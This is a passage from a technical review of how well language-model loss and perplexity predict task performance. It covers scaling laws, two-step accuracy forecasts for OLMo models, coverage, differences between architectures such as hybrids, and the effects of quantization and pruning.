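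A second experiment shows that such reversals are likely on data unlike the training data. Veličković and colleagues trained a Transformer to tell whether a string contains an odd or even number of 1s, using strings of up to 16 bits, and saved a copy of it every 100 steps for 5,000 steps. On new strings of similar length, loss and task score had a correlation of −0.94, meaning that copies with lower loss reliably did better. On strings of 128 bits, the correlation was positive, and the copy that scored best had one of the highest losses and was among the most confident.

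### Predicting text and writing it

When researchers measure loss on held-out text, the model predicts each token from the correct earlier tokens. In use, it has to continue from its own output. If it makes an error in the third line of a calculation, it has to continue from that error or correct it in the fourth, and loss on correct calculations doesn't measure how well it does this. Perplexity overstated the value of the cache in Goodman's speech experiments for the same reason.

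The most probable text is often not the best text, either. Veličković and colleagues cite a 2019 paper in which Holtzman and others got better writing by sampling among the more likely tokens than by searching for the most probable continuation. One reason is that repetitive text can be very probable, because a phrase that has already occurred several times is easy to predict. Suppose a model writes a five-token phrase 20 times, and the loss is 5 nats per token the first time and 0.05 after that. The mean loss over the 100 tokens is about 0.30 nats, which is a perplexity of only 1.35.

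Many researchers use perplexity to check the quality of generated text. Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, tested that practice on methods for making a model write about a chosen concept. These included instructions in the prompt, further training, and activation steering, which changes the model's internal activity while it writes. They collected 1,000 continuations for each combination of model, method and concept. They used one language model to measure the continuations' perplexity and a larger one to rate their fluency from 0 to 2. They also rated 1,200 of the continuations themselves, and the larger model's ratings agreed with theirs reasonably well.

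Perplexity and fluency had a rank correlation of zero across the averages for 48 combinations of model and method. A passage that kept repeating "carrots are carrot" had a perplexity of 4.29, lower than any of the well-formed examples listed with it. The question "What is the sound of the carrot?" had a perplexity of 50.31. It scored that high because it was short, so most of its tokens had little context, and because it used "carrot" in an unusual way. A much simpler measure, the number of different words divided by the total, had a correlation of 0.81 with fluency. Macocco and colleagues caution that this measure might not work on better methods, whose faults are subtler than repetition.

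This experiment measured how well one model predicted another model's writing, not how well a model predicts text written by people. It therefore does not show that models with lower held-out loss write worse, and Macocco and colleagues accept that perplexity may still be suitable for comparing models. For models that generate speech, *On the Fallacy of Global Token Perplexity in Spoken Language Model Evaluation* (2026) proposes other tests, some of which still use likelihood, and reports that they correlate better with human ratings than perplexity averaged over all tokens does. Under these tests, the gap between the best model and human speech was much smaller.

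### What low loss does guarantee

Saunshi, Malladi and Arora (2020), in *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks*, show that a low enough loss guarantees good performance on certain classification tasks. They treat classification as completing a sentence. To classify a film review, one can append "This movie is" and compare the probabilities of words such as "good" and "boring" coming next. More generally, a classifier can give every word in the vocabulary a weight, multiply each weight by the probability that the word comes next, and add up the results. The sign of the total determines which of two classes it chooses.

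Their theorem applies to tasks that this method would solve well if it had the true probabilities. Specifically, some set of weights, none larger than B in size, must achieve a classification loss of at most τ. With a real model's probabilities instead, the best achievable loss satisfies

classification loss ≤ τ + √(2B²ε / γ)

Here ε is the gap between the model's loss and the lowest possible loss, and γ is how well the pretraining text covers the task. If the task's texts make up a thousandth of the pretraining distribution, γ is 0.001.

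The first step of the proof is to apply Pinsker's inequality, a standard result that limits how far the model's probabilities in a context can be from the true ones, given its excess loss there. The second step is to take the worst case, in which all the excess loss falls on the task's texts. If the average excess over all the pretraining text is ε, the average on the task's texts is then ε/γ. With γ = 0.001, a model could have an excess loss of 1,000ε on the task and predict everything else perfectly, which is a more extreme form of the problem in the averaging example.

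In the worst case, the guarantee may rule nothing out. With B = 1 and ε = 0.01, the square root is 0.14 if γ = 1, but 4.5 if γ = 0.001. The hinge loss, one of the classification losses the theorem covers, cannot exceed 2 when the weights are limited by B = 1. Saunshi and colleagues expect errors to be more evenly spread in practice, and they prove a tighter bound for that case. They also checked that classification can realistically be treated as sentence completion. Using a small version of GPT-2, a prompt and the probabilities of at most 30 relevant words, they classified 85.4% of sentences from film reviews correctly, compared with 92.3% when they fine-tuned the model.

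Reducing ε lowers the upper bound on a model's task error, which is a good reason to reduce loss. But the bound doesn't determine which of two models is better, because the model with the higher bound may have an error well below it. The theorem also applies to classifiers fitted to the model's probabilities, not to long answers that the model writes.

### Enough probability on good answers

*The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) argues that what matters for long answers is whether a model gives good ones enough probability to produce them in a reasonable number of attempts. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of N independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. Model A from the averaging example has a 77% chance of giving the right answer at least once in ten attempts, while Model B has only a 46% chance in 100,000. When a program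 can check the answers, a user can generate many and keep a correct one, a method known as Best-of-N. Reinforcement learning similarly needs the model to produce a correct answer before it can reward one.

Chen and colleagues define a quantity they call the coverage profile:

Cov_N = P[π(y | x) / π̂(y | x) ≥ N]

Here x is a prompt, y is an answer drawn from the training data's distribution π, and π̂ is the model. Cov_N is the share of these answers to which the model gives at most 1/N of their probability under π, so despite the name, a lower Cov_N is better. The paper proves that if the data contain good answers, a low Cov_N is necessary and sufficient for Best-of-N to work with about N attempts. It also cites evidence that coverage matters for reinforcement learning, but the minimum conditions for success there are unknown.

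Loss and coverage depend on the same ratio. The model's divergence from the data is the average of the ratio's logarithm, whereas Cov_N counts how often the ratio is very large. A small divergence therefore guarantees good coverage:

Cov_N ≤ KL(π ‖ π̂) / ln(N/e)

This divergence covers the whole answer, so it generally grows with length. At 0.02 nats per token, a 1,000-token answer has a divergence of 20 nats, and the bound is uninformative until N exceeds about 1.3 billion.

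Coverage can be much better than that bound suggests. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is of a kind that never appeared in training, and the model gives it a probability of zero. The expected loss is infinite, but the model still covers the other 99.99% of answers. Chen and colleagues generalize this in their main theorem, which shows that a model that fits its training data as well as possible can achieve good coverage even when its loss is still high. Their bound doesn't depend directly on the length of the answer. They call this result the coverage principle, and it helps explain why next-token prediction prepares models so well for later training.

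The theorem assumes that one of the models considered matches the data's distribution exactly, which is unlikely for real text. It also assumes that prompts used later have the same distribution as those in training. It measures coverage over whole responses, so a model that reaches the right answer by different reasoning can appear to have poor coverage.

In an experiment by Chen and colleagues, coverage got worse while loss kept falling. They trained small Transformers to find paths through networks of numbered points. In the final stage of training, 90% of the problems followed one rule and 10% followed the opposite rule, and the models could not learn to tell which rule applied. Loss fell throughout this stage, but coverage improved only until about halfway. After that, the models reduced their loss further by favoring the common rule, and gave the rare one too little probability.

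In a simplified version, a model that gives each rule's path a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.693 nats and finds the right path within eight attempts 99.6% of the time. A model that gives the common rule's path 0.9 and the rare rule's path 0.1 has a lower loss, 0.325 nats, but it solves only 57% of the rare problems within eight attempts, which reduces its overall success rate to 95.7%. With a single attempt, the second model does better, succeeding 82% of the time instead of 50%. Which model is preferable therefore depends on how many attempts the user can make.

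Nobody can compute Cov_N directly for ordinary text, because the true distribution is unknown. Chen and colleagues instead propose a tournament between saved copies of a model. For each pair, they count the held-out answers to which one copy gives at least N times as much probability as the other. They choose the copy with the best worst-case result against any other copy. In the path-finding experiment, this method picked copies that did better over repeated attempts than the copy with the lowest divergence from the data.

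## How well does loss predict task performance among similar models?

Loss is a much better guide to task performance among models that share a design and differ only in size or amount of training text. Among arbitrary models, one with lower loss can do worse at a task, but developers seldom choose between arbitrary models and often compare versions of one design. They can also forecast the loss of these versions before paying for a large training run.

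### Why developers plan training with loss

Loss falls in a regular way as models get larger and train on more text. The usual formula for this is a scaling law that Hoffmann and others popularized in 2022:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters (the model's weights), and D is the number of training tokens. Developers train a series of small models and choose the constants E, A, B, α and β to fit the models' losses. The N term shrinks as the model grows, and the D term shrinks as the model trains on more text. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and training tokens, so it includes the entropy of the text.

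With this formula, a developer can decide how to spend a budget. Training takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so for a fixed amount of computation C, a larger model has to train on less text. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, show that the loss is lowest when αA/N^α equals βB/D^β, and that in this case

L − E ∝ C^(−αβ/(α + β))

If both exponents are 0.3, each tenfold increase in computation cuts the excess loss, L − E, by 29%. The best way to use 100 times as much computation is to make the model ten times larger and train it on ten times as much text. In 2020, Kaplan and others concluded from loss that models should grow much faster than their training data, which led developers to train several early models on too little text. Hoffmann and others, also using loss, found that model size and training data should grow at the same rate, with about 20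 tokens per parameter.

Experiments on small models also take little compute. If a developer increases the training text in proportion to the model's size, compute rises with the square of that size. Training one model with a billion parameters takes as much compute as training 64 models with 134 million, or 65,536 with 4 million. Models this small often score no better than chance on benchmarks, so a developer can tell which of two designs is better from the models' losses but not from their benchmark scores.

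However, the law appears only if researchers tune the small models well. *Small-Scale Experiments* describes a random search over training settings, such as the learning rate. The losses followed no recognizable law with 4 or 16 combinations for each model size, but they did with 64, and the law was accurate with 256. Larger models were less sensitive to these settings. Small models' need for careful tuning may explain why many researchers have found scaling laws from them unreliable.

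### Forecasting accuracy in two steps

Developers also want to predict how well a large model will do at particular tasks before they train it. A common method, which Meta used for Llama 3, is to forecast the model's loss on the correct answers and then convert that loss into accuracy. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, tested this method on two OLMo 2 models, one with 7 billion parameters trained on about 4 trillion tokens and the other with 13 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion tokens. They fitted their formulas to a "ladder" of 16 small models with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Training the whole ladder took less than 1% of the computation used to train the two large models.

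For each question, they measured the model's loss on the text of the correct answer in bits per byte. They call the average over a test the task loss. To score accuracy, they counted the option with the lowest loss per byte as the model's choice. On Social IQa, a test of reasoning about social situations, they obtained these formulas:

task loss = 0.95 + 1200.94/N^0.45 + 7897.19/D^0.48

accuracy = 1 − 0.60 / (1 + e^(−7.16 × (task loss − 0.89)))

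The smaller OLMo model has 6.89 billion parameters, not counting those that only encode the vocabulary, and was trained on 3.95 trillion tokens. The term with N is therefore 0.045, the term with D is 0.007, and the forecast task loss is 1.002. With that loss, the second formula gives an accuracy of 58.6%. The published forecast, which used constants with more decimal places, was 58.7%. The model's actual accuracy was 59.9%.

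The second formula is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve in which accuracy levels off at 40% when task loss is high and rises toward 100% as the loss approaches zero. By the same formulas, nearly doubling the model's size and adding a trillion tokens lowers the task loss only to 0.990 and raises accuracy by about one point.

| Task | 7B forecast (%) | 7B actual (%) | 13B forecast (%) | 13B actual (%) |
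|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 48.4 | 49.0 | 51.3 | 51.6 |
| HellaSwag | 82.5 | 81.3 | 85.3 | 83.2 |
| PIQA | 81.2 | 82.0 | 82.1 | 83.0 |
| Social IQa | 58.7 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 61.6 |
| CommonsenseQA | 75.7 | 72.6 | 77.6 | 74.1 |
| OpenBookQA | 44.2 | 49.4 | 44.9 | 48.6 |
| ARC-Easy | 76.6 | 84.6 | 77.2 | 87.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | 51.5 | 61.9 | 52.7 | 63.8 |

On the first four tasks, the forecasts were within about 2 points of the actual scores. On the other four, they missed by 6.9 points on average. Some of the success was luck. For the 7B model on Social IQa, the forecast task loss was 4.3% too high, but the curve used to convert loss to accuracy would have overestimated accuracy by 4.7% given the true loss, so the two errors partly canceled. On ARC-Challenge, a set of hard science questions, both steps made the forecast too low. Bhagia and colleagues also left out two tasks on which the ladder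 models did not improve steadily with scale, and the forecasts would probably look less accurate if those tasks were included.

A developer can partly tell in advance which forecasts to distrust. Bhagia and colleagues measured how much the task loss of their largest ladder model varied over its last ten saved copies. Across ten tasks, this variation correlated at 0.82 with the error in the accuracy they predicted for the 7B model by applying the second formula to its true task loss.

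They also tried replacing task loss with ordinary loss on web text, which contains no information about the tasks. Averaged over the eight tasks, the error relative to the actual score fell from 5.9% to 3.0% for the 7B model and from 6.1% to 5.4% for the 13B model. They still preferred task loss because it gave better forecasts for MMLU, the benchmark they cared about most.

All these forecasts are for tests scored by comparing the probabilities a model gives to full answers. When the models had to choose a lettered option instead, every ladder model scored at chance, so there was no trend to extrapolate.

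### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Much of the confidence in loss comes from two 2024 papers. In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues compared about 30 public models on 12 benchmarks. The better a model compressed text from a relevant field, such as code for programming benchmarks, the higher its average score. The relationship was almost linear, with a correlation of about −0.95 between bits per character and score. The result is more impressive because the models came from many developers, but averaging over benchmarks can hide irregularities in individual tasks.

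In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same data. Models with the same loss had about the same task scores, whatever their size. On some tasks, scores stayed near chance until the loss fell below a threshold, then began to rise. Before the loss reached that threshold, a developer could not have predicted the improvement from the scores alone, but after that, loss was a good guide to the score.

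This contributed to a dispute that began in 2022, when Wei and others described abilities as "emergent" if small models lacked them and large ones had them. If such jumps in ability are real, researchers can't use small models to predict what a large one will be able to do. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of the jumps came from how researchers measured performance, for example with scores that require every token of a long answer to be right. Small test sets add to the effect, because a test with 100 questions can hardly distinguish a success rate of 0.1% from zero.

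Better measures remove some of the jumps, but not all. Du and colleagues found thresholds even with measures that give partial credit, and later studies also found abilities that appeared abruptly. Whether or not a better measure removes a jump, a small model's accuracy may not indicate what a larger one can do.

### Why wrong answers matter

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) found in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* that a smoother score does not solve the problem for multiple-choice tests. They tested five families of models on twelve benchmarks. For each question, they calculated the correlation between a model's score and its training compute. They did this at several stages of scoring, from the log probability of the correct answer to whether the model chose it.

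On ARC-Challenge, about 90% of the questions had a correlation above 0.75 at the first stage. The next stage that made a difference was dividing the probability of the correct answer by the total for all the options, which left only 40% of the questions with a correlation that high. Converting the result to right or wrong reduced the correlations further. The Brier score, which gives partial credit based on the probabilities of all the options, did not restore the correlation lost in the division.

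Loss on the correct answer predicts accuracy imperfectly because it doesn't determine how the model divides the rest of the probability. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.4 on a question with four options. It gets the question right if it gives each of the others 0.2, but wrong if it gives one of them 0.6, although the loss on the correct answer is 0.92 nats in both cases. As models improve, they also tend to give more probability to the wrong options, because they learn which answers are plausible. For a given probability of the correct answer, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude.

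Schaeffer and colleagues argue that these fluctuations do not simply average out over a benchmark, because accuracy depends on whether a particular wrong answer overtakes the right one. Accuracy on a whole benchmark can still be fairly regular, as the MMLU forecasts by Bhagia and colleagues show. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, found the same regularity among models that differ more from one another. They fitted a sigmoid from MMLU loss to MMLU accuracy using their own models, and it also worked for Llama 3, Qwen 3 and OLMo 2 models left out of the fit.

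Their results depended on how they asked the questions. With lettered options, the amount of training computation explained only 28% of the variation in loss. When the models had to continue the question with the full answer, it explained 68%, but the best accuracy fell from 82.0% to 57.7%. When Held and colleagues listed the lettered options in the prompt and scored each letter together with its full answer, computation explained 61% of the variation, and the best accuracy was 81.3%. At least some of the erratic results on MMLU were therefore due to the test's format.

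### How often does the relationship hold?

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reexamined 46 tasks from a study by Gadre and others, which had proposed that task performance follows a simple exponential curve in loss. Performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of the tasks (39%). On the others, scores got worse with scale, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to show a pattern or had no trend.

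The choice of text for measuring loss could also reverse a comparison between models. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared models trained on C4, a web collection, with models trained on RedPajama, a broader collection. The RedPajama models did better on CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, at a given loss on C4, but the C4 models did better at a given loss on program code.

Loss may still have been relevant to the 61% of tasks outside the 39% figure, because performance on a task can depend closely on loss but jump suddenly, which can make it hard to forecast from small models. The experimental setups also caused some of the irregularity. Scores on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in Gadre's study but improved steadily in another, which differed in details such as the number of answer choices. BoolQ seemed to have no trend in the second study because that study's models covered too narrow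 a range of losses. Lourie, Hu and Cho recommend that researchers check for a reliable relationship on each task and in their own setting before relying on it.

A later paper from Apple leaves loss out of the forecast altogether. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and tested them on twelve benchmarks. For a fixed number of training tokens per parameter, they related accuracy Q directly to computation C:

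−ln Q = A / C^α

On multiple-choice tests, they first rescaled accuracy so that guessing scored 0 and a perfect result scored 1. If α is 0.3 and a model scores 0.50, ten times as much computation halves −ln Q from 0.693 to 0.347, which raises the score to 0.71. Another factor of ten raises it to 0.84. The curve is S-shaped, like the sigmoid in the two-step method, but has only two constants to estimate.

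They fitted the constants to smaller models and tested them on larger ones. The average error relative to the actual score was 2.0%, compared with 6.4% for the two-step method with a sigmoid. They attribute the difference to errors in the forecast loss that grow when the second step converts it to accuracy, as happened to Bhagia and colleagues on ARC-Challenge. The largest error on a single benchmark was 5.6 points, on GSM8K's mathematics problems.

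Krajewski and colleagues' test was easier than the one with the OLMo models. Their largest held-out models used at most 6.7 times as much computation as the largest models in the fit, while Bhagia and colleagues' two held-out models used about 80 and 200 times as much. Bhagia and colleagues had also tried forecasting accuracy in a single step, with a more complicated formula, but this did worse than the two-step method on four of their eight tasks.

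The direct method works only once models score clearly above chance, and Krajewski and colleagues left out any run less than 5 points above it. Its constants also depend on the training data. When the team trained models only on C4, scores on code and mathematics stayed near chance. A developer who changes the model design has to train a new series of models large enough to have useful scores, whereas loss can reveal an improvement in much smaller models.

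*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates the score that only the top 2% of post-trained models exceed for a given amount of pretraining computation. These upper limits were much more predictable than the scores of base models. They show what a developer might achieve with that much computation, but not what a particular model will score.

### Do models with equal perplexity have equal abilities?

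A developer who only wants to improve a design may not need to forecast scores at all. It would be enough to know that models with the same loss can do the same things. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, provide the main evidence for this. They used more than 6,000 saved copies of models to relate loss on general text to loss on the correct answers of benchmark questions:

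answer loss ≈ K × (text loss − E₁)^κ + E₂

E₁ and E₂ are the lowest losses that the model could reach on the text and on the answers with that training data, and K and κ are constants fitted to the results. The curve shifted substantially when Mayilvahanan and colleagues changed the training data, and slightly even when they only removed duplicate documents from one collection. Changing the tokenizer usually made little difference, and so did replacing a Transformer with Mamba, which processes text quite differently. Model size and training settings had little or no effect. So two models that train on the same data and reach the same text loss should have similar answer losses, even if their designs are very different.

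Models with similar loss on the correct answers can still differ in accuracy, because accuracy also depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers. On ARC-Challenge, for example, a Mamba model's loss on the correct answers improved predictably, closely following the curve, but the model never scored above chance.

*Small-Scale Experiments* goes further and argues that models with the same pretraining data and the same perplexity have the same capabilities. Lourie, Cho and colleagues call this the perplexity–capability correspondence. It doesn't require task performance to improve steadily as loss falls, and developers don't need to know in advance how the two are related. If the correspondence holds, a design that reaches every loss with 20% less computation than another also reaches every score the other can reach with 20% less computation, so developers could choose the better design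 by loss alone.

They assume the correspondence holds, mainly because of the results from Mayilvahanan and colleagues, and add some evidence of their own. They trained models with 4 million to 268 million parameters on one collection of educational web pages, FineWeb-Edu, and tested them on six multiple-choice benchmarks. Models with similar losses had similar accuracy, even when the researchers chose the number and width of the layers at random. This is direct evidence about accuracy, which the earlier study lacked.

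But the models were tiny by current standards, and equal scores mean little on a test that both models answer by guessing. Lourie, Cho and colleagues say that such a check must use tasks on which small models show some ability, such as ARC-Easy. None of the six tests required a long answer, where small differences in each token's probability multiply. The evidence supports the correspondence for small base models on short questions, and applying it to large models is an extrapolation.

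Lourie, Cho and colleagues applied this approach to a question about Transformers that had taken researchers almost three years to settle. Transformers contain normalization steps, which keep the network's internal values within a workable range. The original design placed these steps after each main computation, and a later design placed them before it. The researchers trained hundreds of small models of both kinds, using about as much computation as a handful of runs with a billion parameters. Accuracy followed the same trend with loss in both designs, so they could compare the designs by loss. Over the range they tested, the later design reached a given loss with less computation, which is consistent with developers' current use of it.

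Beyond that range, which design would have the lower loss depended on an assumption about E, the loss that would remain with unlimited computation. The older design would eventually overtake the newer one if each had its own E, but the newer one would stay ahead if they shared the same E. Independent samples of 128 runs at each of four small sizes gave widely different estimates of E, so the experiments could not show which assumption was right. Even if equal loss means equal ability, a developer still has to forecast the large model's loss correctly.

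Developers also cannot use the correspondence between loss and task performance to choose training data, because it no longer holds when the data changes. *Small-Scale Experiments* therefore recommends the method only for improving a model while keeping its training data the same. Someone choosing between two companies' models can rarely assume the data is the same, since companies usually train their models on different text.

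## Which differences between models make equal loss misleading?

Two models trained on the same text to the same loss can still be good at different tasks if they differ in architecture, training method or compression.

### Architecture and shape

Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, trained more than 100 models with ten architectures on the same web text, using one tokenizer. The models followed Google's T5, which learns to restore missing stretches of text, so the loss measures how well they fill gaps rather than how well they predict the next token. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on GLUE, a harder set of tests called SuperGLUE, and SQuAD, which asks questions about short passages. Three of the models had the same pretraining loss, 1.61:

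| Model | Parameters | Loss | GLUE | SuperGLUE | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, large | 738 million | 1.61 | 86.4 | 78.3 | 88.6 |
| Funnel Transformer, extra large | 2.9 billion | 1.61 | 79.8 | 68.0 | 83.7 |
| MLP-Mixer, extra large | 2.9 billion | 1.61 | 57.3 | 58.9 | 65.7 |
| Transformer, tiny | 16 million | 2.47 | 69.3 | 56.9 | 73.6 |

The tiny Transformer in the last row beat the MLP-Mixer on two of the three tests, although its loss was 0.86 higher and it had less than 1% as many parameters.

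The likely cause is how each design combines information from different parts of the input. Many of these tests require a model to compare two texts, such as a question and a passage. A standard Transformer does this with attention, which calculates from the text how much each token should draw on every other token. The Funnel Transformer shortens the sequence from layer to layer, and the MLP-Mixer combines positions in the same pattern for every text. Those designs may be good enough to predict most missing words, which often depend on nearby words.

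Variants closer to the standard Transformer differed less. At a loss of 1.56, a version with a modified output layer scored 79.7 on SuperGLUE and one with gated internal layers scored 74.3. Some of that difference may be chance, because the gated model scored slightly below a gated version a third its size.

The number of layers can matter too. *Scale Efficiently* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2021) compared over 200 Transformers of different shapes. Pretraining loss depended mostly on the number of parameters, but deep, narrow models did better after fine-tuning than expected from their loss. A 36-layer model with 1.1 billion parameters averaged 85.3 on the three tests, while a 24-layer model with 2.9 billion parameters averaged 84.4, even though the smaller model had the higher loss (1.564 versus 1.487).

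It is unclear why depth helps more after fine-tuning. Lourie, Cho and colleagues saw no such effect when they varied the number and width of layers at random, but they tested much smaller models, without fine-tuning.

### Recalling earlier text

Attention takes a lot of computation on long texts because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the length, so developers have tried designs that need less. Recurrent layers, including state-space models such as Mamba and most forms of linear attention, compress everything read so far into a state of fixed size. Other designs use convolutions, which combine tokens with filters learned in training. Many of these models come close to Transformers in average loss but are worse at recalling specific items from earlier in the text.

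Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023), in *Zoology*, traced the difference to a small group of tokens. Suppose an article has mentioned "Tim Rice" and the word "Tim" comes up again. A model can predict "Rice" by looking back, even if it rarely saw the name in training. They counted a token as a recall token if it completed a pair of tokens that had already appeared in the text but had occurred at most 1,250 times in the training data. These made up 6.4% of the test text. At about 360 million parameters, a Transformer and a recurrent model called RWKV had these perplexities:

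| Model | All tokens | Recall tokens | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 9.44 | 1.98 | 10.62 |
| RWKV | 9.79 | 3.82 | 10.51 |

RWKV's loss was 0.66 nats higher than the Transformer's on recall tokens and slightly lower on the other tokens. Because recall tokens are rare, the higher loss on them added only about 0.04 nats to RWKV's overall loss. On average, recall tokens accounted for 82% of the gap between Transformers and the designs that use less compute. A Transformer with 70 million parameters predicted recall tokens better than Hyena, a convolutional model with 1.4 billion.

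Arora and colleagues attribute this to the models' filters, which don't adapt to the text even though the distance back to the relevant word keeps changing. They prove that such a model must get wider as texts get longer to make many recalls, while a Transformer can stay the same width. Earlier researchers missed the problem because they used an artificial recall test with one question per text and a tiny vocabulary, which these models passed perfectly.

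Adding some full attention largely solves the problem. For *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models, most of them hybrids with different ratios of linear to full attention. Reducing the number of linear layers per full-attention layer from 24 to three nearly doubled scores on RULER, a test that includes recall from long inputs, but hardly changed average accuracy on six short benchmarks, including ARC and HellaSwag. A developer who used those short benchmarks to choose the ratio would therefore have missed the difference, and one who used average loss might have missed it too. The largest models had only 1.3 billion parameters and a context of 4,096 tokens.

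Larger hybrid models can now have lower loss than similar Transformers, but their advantage is uneven across tokens. *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (Li and Merrill, 2026) compares two open 7-billion-parameter models, the Transformer Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid. The hybrid's loss was 0.038 nats lower on content words such as nouns and verbs, and 0.024 nats lower on function words such as "the" and "of". Its advantage almost vanished on long strings that had already appeared in the text. In artificial tests, the hybrid was better at tracking which person had which role, while the Transformer was better at predicting the closing bracket that matched an earlier opening one.

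The architecture may not explain all of the hybrid's lower loss. According to *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), the report on that model, its developers also used an improved mix of training data and a different learning-rate schedule, though they had seen similar trends in early runs with the older data.

Hybrids are now common. Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, examined 59 releases from 14 model families and found that hybrids were spreading, though developers had not settled on one design. Among the examples in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (2026), Qwen3.5 has three recurrent layers for each attention layer, while Falcon-H1 runs the two kinds side by side. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that linear layers learn to recall earlier text far more slowly than attention does, and predicts that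 hybrids will need some attention until this improves.

### Same loss, different training

Models with the same architecture can also have the same loss but different weights. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, studied this with artificial text whose true probabilities they could calculate, so they knew the lowest possible loss. Their models learned to fill in missing words. The researchers then trained a simple classifier on each model's internal activity to identify parts of a sentence's grammatical structure. For one kind of text, the lowest possible loss was 3.196:

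| Source of the classifier's input | Loss | Accuracy, task A (%) | Accuracy, task B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9 | 49.2 |
| Model trained to do badly on the tasks | 3.206 | 83.1 | 42.3 |
| The true probabilities themselves | 3.196 | 71.2 | 39.7 |

The true probabilities had the lowest possible loss but gave the worst results. Loss depends only on a model's output, whereas a classifier or further training can use the model's internal activity, which may contain information that the output doesn't reveal.

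Liu and colleagues also found that accuracy kept improving after loss had leveled off, and that larger models scored 2.0 to 6.9 points higher than smaller ones with almost the same loss. The better models were flatter, meaning that small changes to their weights raised the loss less. They prove, under certain assumptions, that a standard training algorithm moves toward flatter solutions once it has reached the lowest loss.

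These experiments show that the effect is possible, not that it is typical. No developer would deliberately train a model to do badly on later tasks, and models of real text are unlikely to be this close to the lowest possible loss. The effect also matters only to people who train a model further or use its internal activity, because two models that gave exactly the same probabilities in every context would answer every prompt the same way.

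Longer pretraining on real text can improve a base model but make it worse after fine-tuning. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained saved copies of OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, to follow instructions. The copy pretrained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion before this fine-tuning, but afterward it was up to 3% worse at following instructions and about 2% worse on several standard benchmarks. It then did no better than a copy pretrained on only 1.5 trillion tokens.

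To find the cause, Springer and colleagues trained much smaller models for different lengths of time and added the same amount of random noise to their weights. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise raised its perplexity. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had a similar effect. At first, extra pretraining improved the models faster than it made them fragile, but eventually the fragility outweighed the improvement. Gentler fine-tuning delayed this point but limited what the models could learn. In these experiments, perplexity measured after fine-tuning did reveal the damage.

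They did not see the problem in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. That may be because it was trained on only about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with about 3,000 for the smaller model. Both figures are far above the 20 that Hoffmann and others recommended, so a model can exceed that ratio without showing the problem.

### Compression

Quantization stores a model's weights, and sometimes its activations, with fewer bits so that the model needs fewer computing resources to run. Pruning sets some of the weights to zero.

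Developers often check a compressed model by its perplexity because this requires no labeled examples. But Jaiswal and others (2024) found that pruning could leave perplexity nearly unchanged while greatly reducing performance on tasks that require knowledge, as Ye, Hazra and colleagues (2026) recount in *Damage Predicts Recovery*.

Ye and colleagues ran a similar test on financial tasks. They compressed the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B in six ways and measured perplexity on WikiText, a collection of encyclopedia articles. The financial tasks included classification, such as judging the sentiment of financial news, and numerical questions, which often required the model to find figures in a report and calculate with them.

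| Version | Perplexity | Classification score | Numerical accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.22 | 65.4 | 62.7 |
| SmoothQuant (8-bit) | 7.33 | 65.6 | 61.9 |
| GPTQ (4-bit) | 7.49 | 64.7 | 57.2 |
| AWQ (4-bit) | 7.62 | 64.1 | 61.0 |
| RTN (4-bit) | 7.96 | 61.7 | 57.6 |
| SparseGPT (half the weights removed) | 9.57 | 51.8 | 44.4 |
| Wanda (half the weights removed) | 18.17 | 46.5 | 21.9 |

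Ranking the six compressed versions by perplexity gave the correct order for classification but not for numerical questions. GPTQ had lower perplexity than AWQ, but its numerical accuracy was 3.8 points worse, and slightly worse than that of RTN, which just rounds the weights. GPTQ also lost more numerical accuracy than AWQ on Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 70B, though only by about one point.

One possible reason is that GPTQ uses a small sample of text to decide how to quantize the weights, and here that sample came from WikiText, as did the text used to measure perplexity. AWQ uses the sample only to set scaling factors. GPTQ may therefore have preserved what matters for encyclopedia text and lost some of what matters for calculation, but the experiment can't confirm this.

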